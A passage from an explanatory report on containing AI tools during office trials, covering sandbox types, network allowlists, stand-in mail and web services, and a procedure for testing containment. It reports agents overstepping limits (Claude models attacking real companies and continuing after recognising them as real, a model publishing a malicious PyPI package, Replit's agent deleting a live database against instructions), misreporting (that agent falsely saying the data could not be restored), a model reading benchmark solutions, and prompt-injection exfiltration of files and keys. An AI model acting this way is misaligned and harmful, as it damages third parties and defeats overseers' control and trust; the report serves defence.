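The credential limit protects a key from theft but may still let the agent use it. When a Docker user supplies a key, a program outside the virtual machine adds it to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent never receives the key. A request to publish a page would still reach the website with a valid key attached. Docker does something similar with SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to servers and code hosts. If the user's computer has a key-holding program running in the usual way, code in the sandbox can use it to sign a login. The key to the live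 website therefore has to be absent during a trial, not just hidden from the agent.

Connectors bypass the sandbox. Docker runs local MCP servers on the user's computer with ordinary rights, and remote ones run elsewhere, so an agent in a closed virtual machine can still send mail if it has a mail connector. The same applies to cloud sessions of Claude Cowork, where Anthropic's servers make the connector calls, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. This keeps the connectors' tokens out of the sandbox, but closing the sandbox's network does not disable the connectors, which have to be disconnected separately.

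Docker's sandboxes can also share a folder of "skills", which are instructions and scripts that agents load when needed. An agent in a sandbox with write access to the folder can change a script that an agent in another sandbox later runs. Docker's page on sandbox security gives different defaults for this folder, read-only in the main text and read-write in the description of a diagram. Creating a trial's sandbox with `--skills=off` avoids relying on either default.

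### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file or make a network connection.

A process sandbox is the lightest type. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the user's computer, and the kernel blocks certain requests from them. A container gives a program its own view of the files and other running programs, but usually still relies on the host computer's kernel. Hardened containers reduce that reliance. The one behind claude.ai uses gVisor, software that handles most of a program's requests so that few reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is isolated from the host by a program called a hypervisor. A flaw in the host's kernel can let a program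 escape a process sandbox or an ordinary container, while escaping a virtual machine generally takes a flaw in the hypervisor or in something that connects the virtual machine to the host.

Anthropic has used all three types, one for each of its main products:

| | Claude Code | claude.ai (running code) | Claude Cowork (original desktop design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Hardened container on Anthropic's servers | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
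| What a mistake can damage | The project folder, and more if a command runs outside the sandbox | One session's temporary files | The folder the user shared, and whatever the connectors reach |
| What the user must understand | Shell commands, whenever a prompt appears | Nothing about commands | Nothing about commands, but which folders and connectors to add |
| What it costs | Very little time, but some interruptions | A short start-up, no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | Starting a whole virtual machine, which security software can't see into |

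Anthropic isolates these products differently because it thinks isolation should be stronger where users are less able to judge the agent's next action. Programmers can read most shell commands and already install software from strangers regularly, so Claude Code could rely on their approval at first. Anthropic later added the process sandbox described earlier because of approval fatigue. Most office workers can't judge a shell command, so Cowork needed a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval.

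In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside had the authority to grant it an exception. This was the strictest of the three designs. If anything went wrong while the virtual machine was starting, Cowork didn't work at all. Failing closed in this way is safe, but the agent can't help the user find out what went wrong, and staff who need to finish a task may turn to a less restricted tool.

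Anthropic then moved user conversation and planning outside the virtual machine but left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections generated code can use. Anthropic now says that when the virtual machine fails, commands and code return "workspace unavailable", while the file and web tools keep working. These tools follow the application's own permission rules, so the desktop version has two boundaries, and a test of the virtual machine would not cover those rules.

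By October 2026 most of this applied only to older installations. Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, each in a temporary sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All traffic passes through a proxy (a program that forwards or refuses requests) outside the sandbox, and Enterprise organisations start with no network access. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026 still run on the device. Any local file that the agent opens in a cloud session is processed on Anthropic's servers, so people who count those servers as outside the contained environment can't use cloud sessions for a trial.

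Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on staff computers to watch programs for suspicious behaviour, but it can't see inside either version of Cowork. The desktop version is isolated, so it appears to the software as a single process, and cloud sessions don't run on the computer at all. Administrators can export event logs instead, but according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, these leave out prompts, answers and tool inputs unless somebody turns them on. An organisation whose rules require live monitoring of every computer should settle this with its security staff before the trial begins.

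For a small office, a virtual machine is usually the easiest contained environment to reason about, because only a few things cross its boundary. By contrast, a process sandbox on a colleague's everyday laptop runs on the same machine as years of saved logins.

### Default-deny egress

A default-deny rule for egress, the network traffic leaving an environment, blocks every connection except those to addresses on an allowlist. This is safer than allowing everything except known bad addresses, because nobody can list every website where a draft could end up.

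Sandbox products differ in the network access they allow by default. Docker's local sandboxes deny network access by default, while those from Vercel, a web-hosting company, have unrestricted internet access unless the customer chooses another mode. On its agentic platform, Docker applies a policy named Open to every sandbox by default, and allow rules from different policies add up. While Open applies, adding a short allowlist doesn't restrict access, and blocking an address requires an explicit deny rule.

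Name lookups can also carry a little text out of the environment, even if it refuses the connection that would follow. Before a program connects to a website, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address, and that request reaches whoever runs the name server for that site. Vercel's strictest mode blocks lookups too, and Docker sends them through a resolver that follows the network policy. E2B, a service that runs AI-generated code, allows a public name server whenever a customer allows a site by name, unless the customer turns that off, according to its *Internet access* documentation.

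Many trials need the network only to install software. Modal's *Networking and security* describes how to start a sandbox with open access, install the software, and then restrict or close access without restarting. For containment, the network should close before any private data or generated content enters the sandbox. Modal's example restricts access to OpenAI's API and every address under github.com, which is still broad.

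### What an allowed address permits

An allowlist filter checks only the address being contacted. Adding an address for one purpose therefore makes everything that anyone can do at that address possible from inside the environment.

Docker's default list includes the broad entry `*.googleapis.com`, where the asterisk stands for any name. Docker acknowledges that this covers many services besides Google's AI models. Gmail and Google's file storage both have programming interfaces at addresses of that form, so an entry added to reach a model also lets the agent reach a mail service. The agent would still need credentials to log in, but the limit on its credentials is then the only safeguard against it sending email. The command `sbx policy ls` lists the active rules, and the user can remove the ones the trial doesn't need. In an older version of its documentation, Docker gives the same warning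 about github.com, since allowing that domain also lets in strangers' content and an agent could use the site to send data out.

The Cowork flaw mentioned earlier shows why withholding credentials may not be enough. Willison (2026) recorded it on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* and credited the discovery to the security company PromptArmor. Cowork correctly kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but the malicious file contained a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used that key to upload the user's files. The upload succeeded because the key was valid, the address was on the list of permitted addresses, and no rule limited which keys could be used there.

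Anthropic fixed the flaw by checking the account as well as the address. A proxy inside the virtual machine now inspects each request to Anthropic's service and allows only those with the token issued to that session. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, protections inside the virtual machine depend on the agent not taking control of it. Two of the six isolation mechanisms in Anthropic's desktop design would still work if the agent gained full control, and Anthropic relies on those two for most of the protection.

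An allowlist can also fail by letting material in, as one did in August 2026. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, was evaluating Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a set of security puzzles. Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, reports that the sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed GitHub and the sites programmers install packages from. The model checked what it could reach, downloaded the benchmark's public repository from GitHub and read the solutions in it.

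Frontier called this a leak in a test environment built with Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute rejected the claim and said users are responsible for configuring the software, according to Ticong (2026) in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, conceded the leak but blamed the model for taking advantage of it. He may be right about the model, though his company sells such evaluations. However, the tester controlled only the configuration. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* doesn't count the case as an escape, because the model used a connection that the rules permitted.

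In a trial that holds output until review, access to GitHub is risky more because the model could publish something than because it could cheat. GitHub supplies packages, but it also hosts public pages, comments and pull requests, and it is where OpenAI's model opened the unwanted pull request described earlier. Before adding an address to an allowlist, the person responsible can check what else the site offers, whether it accepts uploads, whose account would receive them, and whether it fetches other addresses on request. If the site seems unsafe, they can download the needed files beforehand and leave the address off the list.

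### Indirect paths and layers that the agent can't change

A common way to keep a sandbox from needing access to public package sites is to run an internal service that holds copies of the packages, so the sandbox needs to reach only that service. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models reached the public internet from an isolated test environment through a shared package service of this kind.

The sandbox had access to the service, which had internet access so that it could fetch packages. Lampson's transitivity rule applies here too. OpenAI has since announced several changes to its research systems, most of which have a small-scale equivalent.

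The network rules sit in two layers, one in the sandbox and one in the infrastructure around it. The layers are meant to be independent, so that a flaw in one doesn't disable the other, which rules out putting both in the same program. For example, an office could restrict the virtual machine's network access in the sandbox settings and also connect the computer to a separate network whose firewall allows only the required addresses.

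OpenAI also prohibits high-risk work from reaching the internet indirectly through other services, except for a tightly controlled one that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific tasks. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services. For an office, the nearest equivalent is to install packages before the trial and then remove the sandbox's access to the service that supplied them. If that service has to stay reachable, it should have no internet connection during the trial, and the trial's account should not be able to write to it.

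Finally, OpenAI is adding controls intended to prevent a workload, or a service it has compromised, from changing its own network boundary or creating a new path out. In Docker's design, the agent is an administrator inside the virtual machine, but the program that enforces the network policy runs on the host, where the agent's administrator rights don't apply. If the sandbox's settings file is in a folder the agent can write to, the agent may be able to loosen the rules for its next session. An agent with access to the cloud account that hosts the sandbox may also be able to loosen them.

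OpenAI's report describes what these changes are supposed to do but gives no test results, so nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how well they work. The changes are sensible, and each addresses a weakness that the incident exposed.

### A harmful request from a trusted colleague

Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, mentioned earlier, shows why these limits have to hold even when the user is honest and the model is doing what the user asked. A researcher had emailed the employee a prepared prompt that looked like a list of routine set-up steps. One step told Claude to read the file where the employee's computer kept its cloud service keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of the 25 runs.

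Anthropic says its model-level defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, such as a command hidden in a web page. In this case the user had typed the instruction, so the defences found no conflict. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

A file limit that kept the folder with the keys outside the sandbox would have stopped Claude from reading them, leaving it nothing to send. A network limit would have blocked the sending step, because the outside address would not have been on the allowlist. Neither limit depends on anyone noticing that the request is harmful.

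Either the file limit or the network limit would have stopped this prompt, but a slightly different prompt could get past one of them. With only the file limit, a prompt could target documents inside the project instead of the keys. With only the network limit, it could have the keys sent to a permitted address, as happened with Cowork. Claude Code's standard sandbox allows reading, so anyone who relies on it has to separately block access to the folders that contain keys.

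The 25 runs all used one prompt, so they don't measure how often Claude generally falls for deceptive requests. Blocking the outside address, though, would have kept the count at zero however persuasive the email was.

### Stand-ins for tools that can't go in a sandbox

An assistant built into a hosted mailbox or a website editor runs on the vendor's servers, where the customer can't restrict its files, processes or network. But the customer controls the account the assistant uses and the services linked to that account, and can replace each service with a stand-in so that the assistant can complete its steps without its output reaching anyone.

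The charity from the earlier example would need four contained destinations for the assistant's output: its own email account, which belongs to no mailing group, forwards nothing and has none of the staff's contacts; a copy of the website behind a login; a folder that no workflow rule monitors; and a private chat channel with only the reviewers in it. The staff would then connect the assistant to these and nothing else.

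The best stand-in for a real mail server is one that accepts messages but never delivers them. Programs such as Mailpit, and the test inboxes of services such as Mailtrap, accept mail like an ordinary outgoing server, then keep each message and show it on a web page. The sender sees a successful delivery, and reviewers can read the message as a customer would have received it. Real mail can still go out if someone turns on Mailpit's optional setting for passing messages to a real server, or mistakenly gives the tool the login details for Mailtrap's separate sending service.

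This works only if someone can change the tool's outgoing mail server. An assistant inside Gmail always sends through Google, so an administrator has to restrict who the trial account can send to instead.

Test recipients need addresses that can't belong to anyone. An invented address such as maria@testcharity.com may well exist. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set aside four domain endings that nobody can register: .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost. A message to maria@donor.test therefore has no public destination. The names example.com, example.net and example.org are also reserved, but they have working websites, so opening a draft that contains an image address at example.com still sends a request to a real server.

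Reserved addresses have drawbacks. Some tools reject .test addresses as invalid, in which case the office can use a subdomain that it owns and has pointed at the test mail server. Mailing services may also penalise an account whose messages keep failing. A message to a .test address fails whether or not the environment holds mail back, so its failure doesn't show containment. Testing containment requires an address that could receive the message if it got out.

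Trials should also use invented data, especially when a connector is new. Anthropic advises treating any remote connector from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and running it on fake data first, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage. Even a trustworthy connector brings in text written by strangers. For example, a GitHub connector can pass every security check and still load a project description containing planted instructions. If the trial uses an invented customer list, those instructions can't cause real customer records to leak from it.

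Invented data tends to be too tidy. A real mailing list has people with one name, people with four, and a phone number in the address field. The charity could copy the structure of its real list and replace every name, address and number, while keeping irregularities like these. Somebody then has to search the free-text notes, where real email addresses often remain.

### Test buttons and copied systems

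Stand-ins are necessary partly because features that seem safe for testing may not be. On workflow platforms, the "test" button usually carries out the real action. In Zapier, testing a step that sends an email or creates a post actually sends the email or creates the post, because the test is meant to confirm that the connection works and the platform can only do that by using it. Running a workflow manually from the n8n editor also runs its steps against the real services.

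A person building a workflow can avoid this by connecting the stand-in account before testing the step. Zapier also lets the user skip the test. In n8n, the user can turn off the sending step, or pin sample data to it so that a manual run uses the sample instead of running the step. Pinned data has no effect when the workflow runs automatically, so it gives no protection once someone activates the workflow.

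Copied systems are the other risk, as with the staging site described earlier that kept the original's mail settings. A copy of a WordPress site usually includes the database, where plugins commonly store their settings, including the mail server's address and password. The copy may also contain scheduled posts and unsent reminders. WordPress normally checks for overdue tasks when somebody visits the site, so a colleague who opens the copy to test it may trigger a month of reminders.

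Some vendors guard against this. New Salesforce test copies, which the company calls sandboxes, start with outgoing mail restricted to system messages such as password resets. An administrator can lift the restriction, and a colleague who finds that test messages don't arrive may well ask for that. With other systems, the order of work has to provide the protection:

1. Make the copy on a machine with no outgoing network access.
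2. Replace the mail settings with those of the test mail server, and put every payment service in test mode.
3. Delete or pause scheduled posts, queued messages and recurring tasks.
4. Replace stored keys and webhook addresses, including those that belong to plugins.
5. Put the site behind a login.
6. Open only the network access that the trial needs, and then let the assistant in.

A fresh copy of the live site brings back the live settings, so whoever refreshes the staging site has to repeat the whole list.

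### Replit and the shared database

Separating test systems from live ones matters even more when an agent can run commands. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based service for writing and hosting software. By his own account, posted as it happened, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which had records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it.

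Under this report's definitions, the deletion was a release. Lemkin's instruction did not stop the agent, just as Summer Yue's did not stop her inbox agent. The underlying fault was that the agent developed and tested the application on its live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss without changing anything.

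The test and live environments need separate credentials as well as separate data. If the test database sits beside the live one and the same password opens both, the agent can reach live records by getting one name wrong in a command. The trial should have its own database, with a login that does not work on the live one. Only a person with a different login should be able to move a change from test to live. Backups are still necessary, but they would not have helped if the agent had messaged those 1,200 executives.

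### Three grades of containment

Few offices need every measure for every tool. The necessary minimum depends on what the tool is able to do:

| Grade | What the tool can do | Minimum environment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting only | Show text to the person who asked for it | A separate account with no connectors and with memory off. No share links. Reviewers read the drafts as plain text |
| Code execution | Run generated code during a session that a person started | A virtual machine or hardened container with a private copy of the files, no credentials, and no network once the software is installed. Nobody runs or opens the results outside before review |
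| Autonomous agent | Choose and carry out its own steps, often for hours and through connectors | A virtual machine with a stand-in for every connected service. Network rules in two independent layers that the agent can't change. Short-lived credentials that work only on the stand-ins. No right to edit automations, schedules or its own settings. A way to stop it from outside the model |

Drafting doesn't need a virtual machine because the tool takes no actions, provided that the vendor's servers count as part of the contained environment for the trial. The risks in drafting come from connectors, previews and sharing. When a tool runs code, most of the effort goes into handling the files that leave the sandbox, because a script that was harmless there can do damage on a laptop with network access and saved passwords.

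An autonomous agent needs more containment because nobody can foresee which steps it will take. Jing and colleagues cite research on agents whose individual tool calls look harmless but whose full sequence of calls does not, so limits that check one action at a time may miss the result. Such agents also keep notes and memories between sessions. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in any of these will reload each time the agent starts, so a trial is safer if each session begins from a clean copy.

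The grade should depend on what the tool can do, even if staff intend to use it only for drafts. Its abilities have become harder to judge from the product's name. Anthropic is merging chat and Cowork for Pro and Max customers, and Claude will select either a quick answer or a longer task for each request. A colleague on one of those plans who asks for a newsletter might get a draft in the chat window or start an agent that opens files and runs code. Chat and Cowork remain separate for Team and Enterprise organisations for now.

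An office that can't provide the third grade can still learn something about an autonomous agent's writing by giving the same model the same brief in a drafting-only account and reviewing the text there. Testing how the agent behaves with tools has to wait until the stand-ins are ready.

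## Testing that the boundary holds

A test environment can seem contained while one of its connections is still open. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions said that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the environment, which came from the testing company Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection.

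### Break-ins through an open connection

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It went through 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that had led to a break-in.

Four of the six had the same victim. The exercise's target was an invented company whose name matched the domain of a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online and attacked that instead. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

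In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

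The earliest incident dates from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. Anthropic thinks carefully checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* deals mainly with how an invented name came to match a real domain. The company normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but the check missed this domain because it was little known. The instructions also gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular's post doesn't explain the difference, and,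 as The Record points out, it doesn't give the total number of incidents.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had also broken into another company's system. Willison (2026) quotes its spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. A day earlier, OpenAI (2026) had reported incidents at two outside testing partners. One was Irregular, where a model had attacked a real website because the site's domain matched the fictional target's name, according to another post by Willison (2026).

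Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular stressed this was not a "sandbox escape". Anthropic's account supports this, since its models got out through an open connection without having to break any security control. These incidents are more instructive for an ordinary office than an escape through an unknown software flaw, because anyone with access to the test machine could have found the open connection with one command before the first run.

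### Why clean runs are weak evidence

Instead of testing the boundary, people often watch the tool at work and take the absence of leaks as reassurance. The strength of that reassurance depends on the number of runs. Let p be the chance that any one run leaks. If p is the same in every run and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n clean runs would still have a 5% chance of happening:

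(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean runs, the leak rate could still be about 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%.

Irregular says that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, though the two companies counted different sets of runs. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident, and 1,000 runs would give less than a 10% chance. An office trial might produce a few hundred runs in a month, so it would probably miss incidents this rare.

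The formula assumes that runs are independent, meaning that you can't use the result of one to predict the result of another. In practice, runs that share a request, a model or a faulty setting tend to leak or stay clean together. Four of Anthropic's six break-ins came from the one scenario with the matching name, and no number of clean runs of some other scenario would have revealed the problem. If an office tries ten different requests thirty times each, its 300 clean runs may in the worst case count as only ten, which would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 26%. The formula also assumes that somebody would notice a leak.

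Even with enough independent runs, watching the tool doesn't directly measure whether the boundary is closed. A run leaks only if a path is open and the model uses it. In Irregular's environment the path was open, yet nearly every run ended without a break-in because the models found what they needed inside the boundary.

A direct connection attempt tests the boundary independently of the model's behavior. If someone on the test machine requests a page from an outside server and the page arrives, that one attempt shows the path is open. A refusal is weaker evidence because it applies only to one address, from one machine, under the settings at the time. A full test therefore needs an attempt on every known route, repeated whenever the setup changes.

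### The test procedure

1. Confirm that the protection is active. The evidence should come from the current session, such as a status command or a log entry showing that the sandbox started. A settings file shows only what somebody asked for.
2. Make one permitted action succeed, such as saving a draft. Otherwise an expired password or a dead network connection will produce a row of refusals that looks like containment.
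3. Make one harmless forbidden attempt on each route. This is the negative test, and the route passes if the attempt is refused and the refusal appears in a log.
4. Check the destination as well as the tool's report. An assistant may report that it couldn't publish a page that is in fact online, or that it sent a message that never left.
5. Plant a canary, a unique harmless marker, in the test content and look for it outside the environment.
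6. Record the date, the versions of the tool, the model and the sandbox, and the result.

For the third step, the tester should make the attempt directly, using the tool's own credentials from the place where the tool runs. If the tester just asks the assistant to publish something and the assistant declines, the website never receives a request and the boundary remains untested. With some hosted assistants, the tester can only send a request by asking the assistant to do it. The tester then has to word the prompt so that the assistant actually tries, and look for the refusal in the receiving service's log.

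Each forbidden attempt should target a destination outside the boundary that the testers control, such as a second mailbox or a small test website, so that if the boundary fails, the test content reaches only them. The testers should also make the same attempt from an ordinary computer outside the environment, where it ought to succeed. Otherwise, if the test website is down, an attempt from inside will fail even though the path is open, and the office will record a false pass. For the same reason, an attempt that times out without a log entry is inconclusive and needs repeating.

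Canaries work best when each route has its own. A phrase such as "heron lantern folder 17" is unlikely to occur anywhere else and would be harmless if published. If it appears on the website, the staff can tell from the word "folder" which route it took. Canaries can also go into the data that the tool reads. For example, testers can add an invented donor whose email address they control, so that they receive a message if the assistant ever writes to the whole list. For previews and remote images, the canary can be a web address on the test website, whose log records any request for it.

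Not finding a canary outside the sandbox is weaker evidence of containment than finding one is of a leak. The tester may have looked in the wrong place or stopped too soon, since an automation may run only once a day. A tool that summarises or translates the text may also drop the canary phrase while releasing the rest.

Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a vendor's blog post, also suggests confirming that deleting the sandbox does not delete the logs, since they record refused attempts.

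After the separate tests, the office can give the tool one ordinary task from beginning to end and look for the canaries again. Matthew Rogers of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends this kind of full test to operators of critical infrastructure who plan to isolate their systems in an emergency. He said short, isolated tests can give the impression that everything works, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. The communications office has the same problem with its AI tool, because two of its four paths pass through software that no single test covers.

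### Testing the communications office's four paths

Suppose the office has now closed its four paths. The assistant's website account can only write drafts. The assistant saves files in a new folder and no longer has access to the old one, and the volunteer's workflow rule is paused. Changes to the events site's main branch require a staff member's approval. The chat app can post only in the reviewers' private channel.

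| Path | Permitted action | Forbidden attempt | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant → main website | Save a draft | Request publication of a one-line post with the assistant's token | The list of posts, and the website while logged out |
| Assistant → shared folder → workflow rule → main website | Save a file in the new folder | Save a file in the old folder | Both folders, the rule's run history and the website |
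| Assistant → repository → automatic build → events site | Propose a change on a side branch | Save a change directly to the main branch, then try to approve and merge the assistant's own proposal | The main branch, the build log and the events site |
| Assistant → chat channel | Post in the reviewers' channel | Post in the channel with the two agency guests | That channel, from a guest's account |

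The first test is the riskiest because a failure puts a post on the live website. If the site emails new posts to subscribers, they will all receive it and nobody can recall the email, so the office should pause those emails before the test. The office can also try the test on a private copy of the site with the same accounts, but it still needs to run the test on the live site even if the copy passes.

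The second path needs two tests because the office closed it in two places. Even if the assistant can't save to the old folder, the workflow rule may still be running. A colleague should put a canary file in the old folder by hand and wait at least as long as the rule normally takes. The new folder needs the same wait after a test file is saved there. Saving to that folder is permitted, but a forgotten rule on it would send the file somewhere else.

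For the events site, the canary can go in a comment in the page's code. Visitors won't see it, but it will be in the page's source if the build service publishes the change. The build log is worth reading even after a refusal, because some services build a public preview of every side branch. If this one does, the permitted action has already released the text.

The chat test is the simplest. The staff can warn the two guests to expect a message marked as a test, then try to post it with the app's token. The office should record each attempt, for example: "4 November, 10:15. Publish request from the assistant's account, refused, error in the website log. Canary absent from the public site at 10:20 and 16:00."

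### GitLab's sandbox check

The first step of the procedure may seem unnecessary, but some sandboxes let the work go ahead when they fail to start. GitLab's software hosts code and runs builds, and its Duo Agent Platform also runs AI agents on remote machines called runners. GitLab calls each agent's task a flow. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a flow runs inside a sandbox only if three conditions hold:

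- The image, which is the ready-made set of software that the flow runs in, contains Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT), the program that enforces the limits.
- The flow runs on a runner.
- The job has enough rights to create user and mount namespaces, the Linux features that give a program its own view of accounts and files.

GitLab warns in its guide to verifying the sandbox that "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected". By default, if SRT is missing or can't create the sandbox, the flow runs without one and can contact any address the runner can reach, regardless of the network rules. The agent still completes its task, so a colleague who looks only at the result will see nothing wrong. The job's log does contain a warning, which in one case ends with "running command directly without sandbox".

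Since version 19.6, the owner of a top-level group can tick "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". Without a sandbox, the job then stops with an error, and no project in the group can turn the requirement off. Octopus Deploy, whose software automates releases, uses the same sandbox program with a stricter default. If someone selects the sandbox on a Windows machine, where it doesn't work, the step fails with an error, according to the company's *Claude Agent Step security and compliance*.

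A job meets GitLab's requirement if it has any program with the command name `srt`. If a project supplies its own image or a `setup_script` (a list of commands that run before the flow), the project determines which program that is. GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation in such projects.

The set-up script also runs outside the sandbox, before SRT starts, and has access to the login token of whoever triggered the flow. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can therefore influence what runs under a colleague's identity, as GitLab explains in its security documentation. The Japanese version of GitLab's verification guide advises keeping the script short and requiring a security reviewer to approve changes to it. For a trial, GitLab's default image with no set-up script is simpler. A project that needs a custom image or a set-up script can put a firewall around the runner,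 which limits the flow even if the sandbox never starts.

GitLab suggests testing the rules with a flow that prints evidence in the job log. To follow the procedure above, the tester would first search the log for the warning. The flow would then contact the organisation's own GitLab address, which the sandbox always permits, and then a test website that isn't on the allowlist. The website's log should show no request from the runner. The flow could also try to read a dummy file in the SSH key folder, and the sandbox should block this attempt.

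Two details could produce a misleading pass. First, GitLab reads the configuration file only from the project's default branch, so a tester who edits the file on a side branch and runs a flow is testing the old settings. Second, the `include_recommended_allowed` setting adds well over a hundred addresses to the allowlist, including PyPI, where Mythos 5 published its package, and GitHub's service for sharing snippets of text. A test that tries only an unlisted address will pass even when all of these are open. The setting is off by default, but a project's own file can turn it on if the administrator lets projects extend the network rules.

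The sandbox also has to let the agent reach GitLab, so the tester should separately check whether content can escape through a repository and an automatic build.

### Anthropic's practices for evaluators

Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Four of these practices concern testing the boundary.

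Evaluators should verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. By default the sandbox should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model. The keys for that service should stay outside the sandbox. If Anthropic and Irregular had checked this in April by trying to reach any public website, they would have seen that the environment didn't match the description in the prompt.

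Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model itself look for weaknesses. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the whole exercise, and the sandbox has no internet access while it runs. Ideally, the sandbox sits inside a second one, so a model that escapes the first is still inside the second.

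Having a model try to escape the sandbox can find routes that no human tester thought of, unlike the direct attempts described above. But a failed escape is again evidence from behaviour, with the same statistical limits as any other clean run. That may be why Anthropic recommends doing this at length before evaluations that will run hundreds or thousands of times. A small office has little reason to try it, because it would need a second sandbox and somebody able to follow what the model is doing, and it can test the routes on its list directly.

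The third practice is to make sure the task has a solution. If a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which can take them outside the exercise. In two of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude went looking online after failing to reach its fictional target. The equivalent for an office is to check that the test mailbox and the copy of the website respond before the session begins, because an assistant that can't save to the copy may try the real website.

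Finally, evaluators should phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain clear whether or not a connection exists. If the prompt instead states as fact that "You do not have internet access" and this is wrong, the model may take a real website for part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably not have gone online in these incidents if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. It hasn't published a test of this, and Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that the target was real. Changing the wording is easy, but it doesn't close the connection.

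These practices can't prevent every incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so checking whether the connection was closed would not have revealed a fault.

Misconfigurations were also common. When Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various faults in the sandboxes' configuration, although none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give voluntary guidance to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to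 National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### Four sandboxes compared

A product's description doesn't show how well its sandbox works on a particular machine. The German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting tested four sandboxes for coding agents, including two it had developed, and published the results in *AI Insight #5* on 14 September 2026. It checked whether each one protected a file of invented passwords, prevented reading and writing outside the project folder, controlled network traffic in both directions and limited dangerous commands. The agent's own approval prompts were off, so only the sandbox could stop the agent, and none of the four blocked everything.

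| Sandbox | What held | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox, on a Mac | Writing outside the project, gaining extra rights | Reading files, network access. The password file left the machine |
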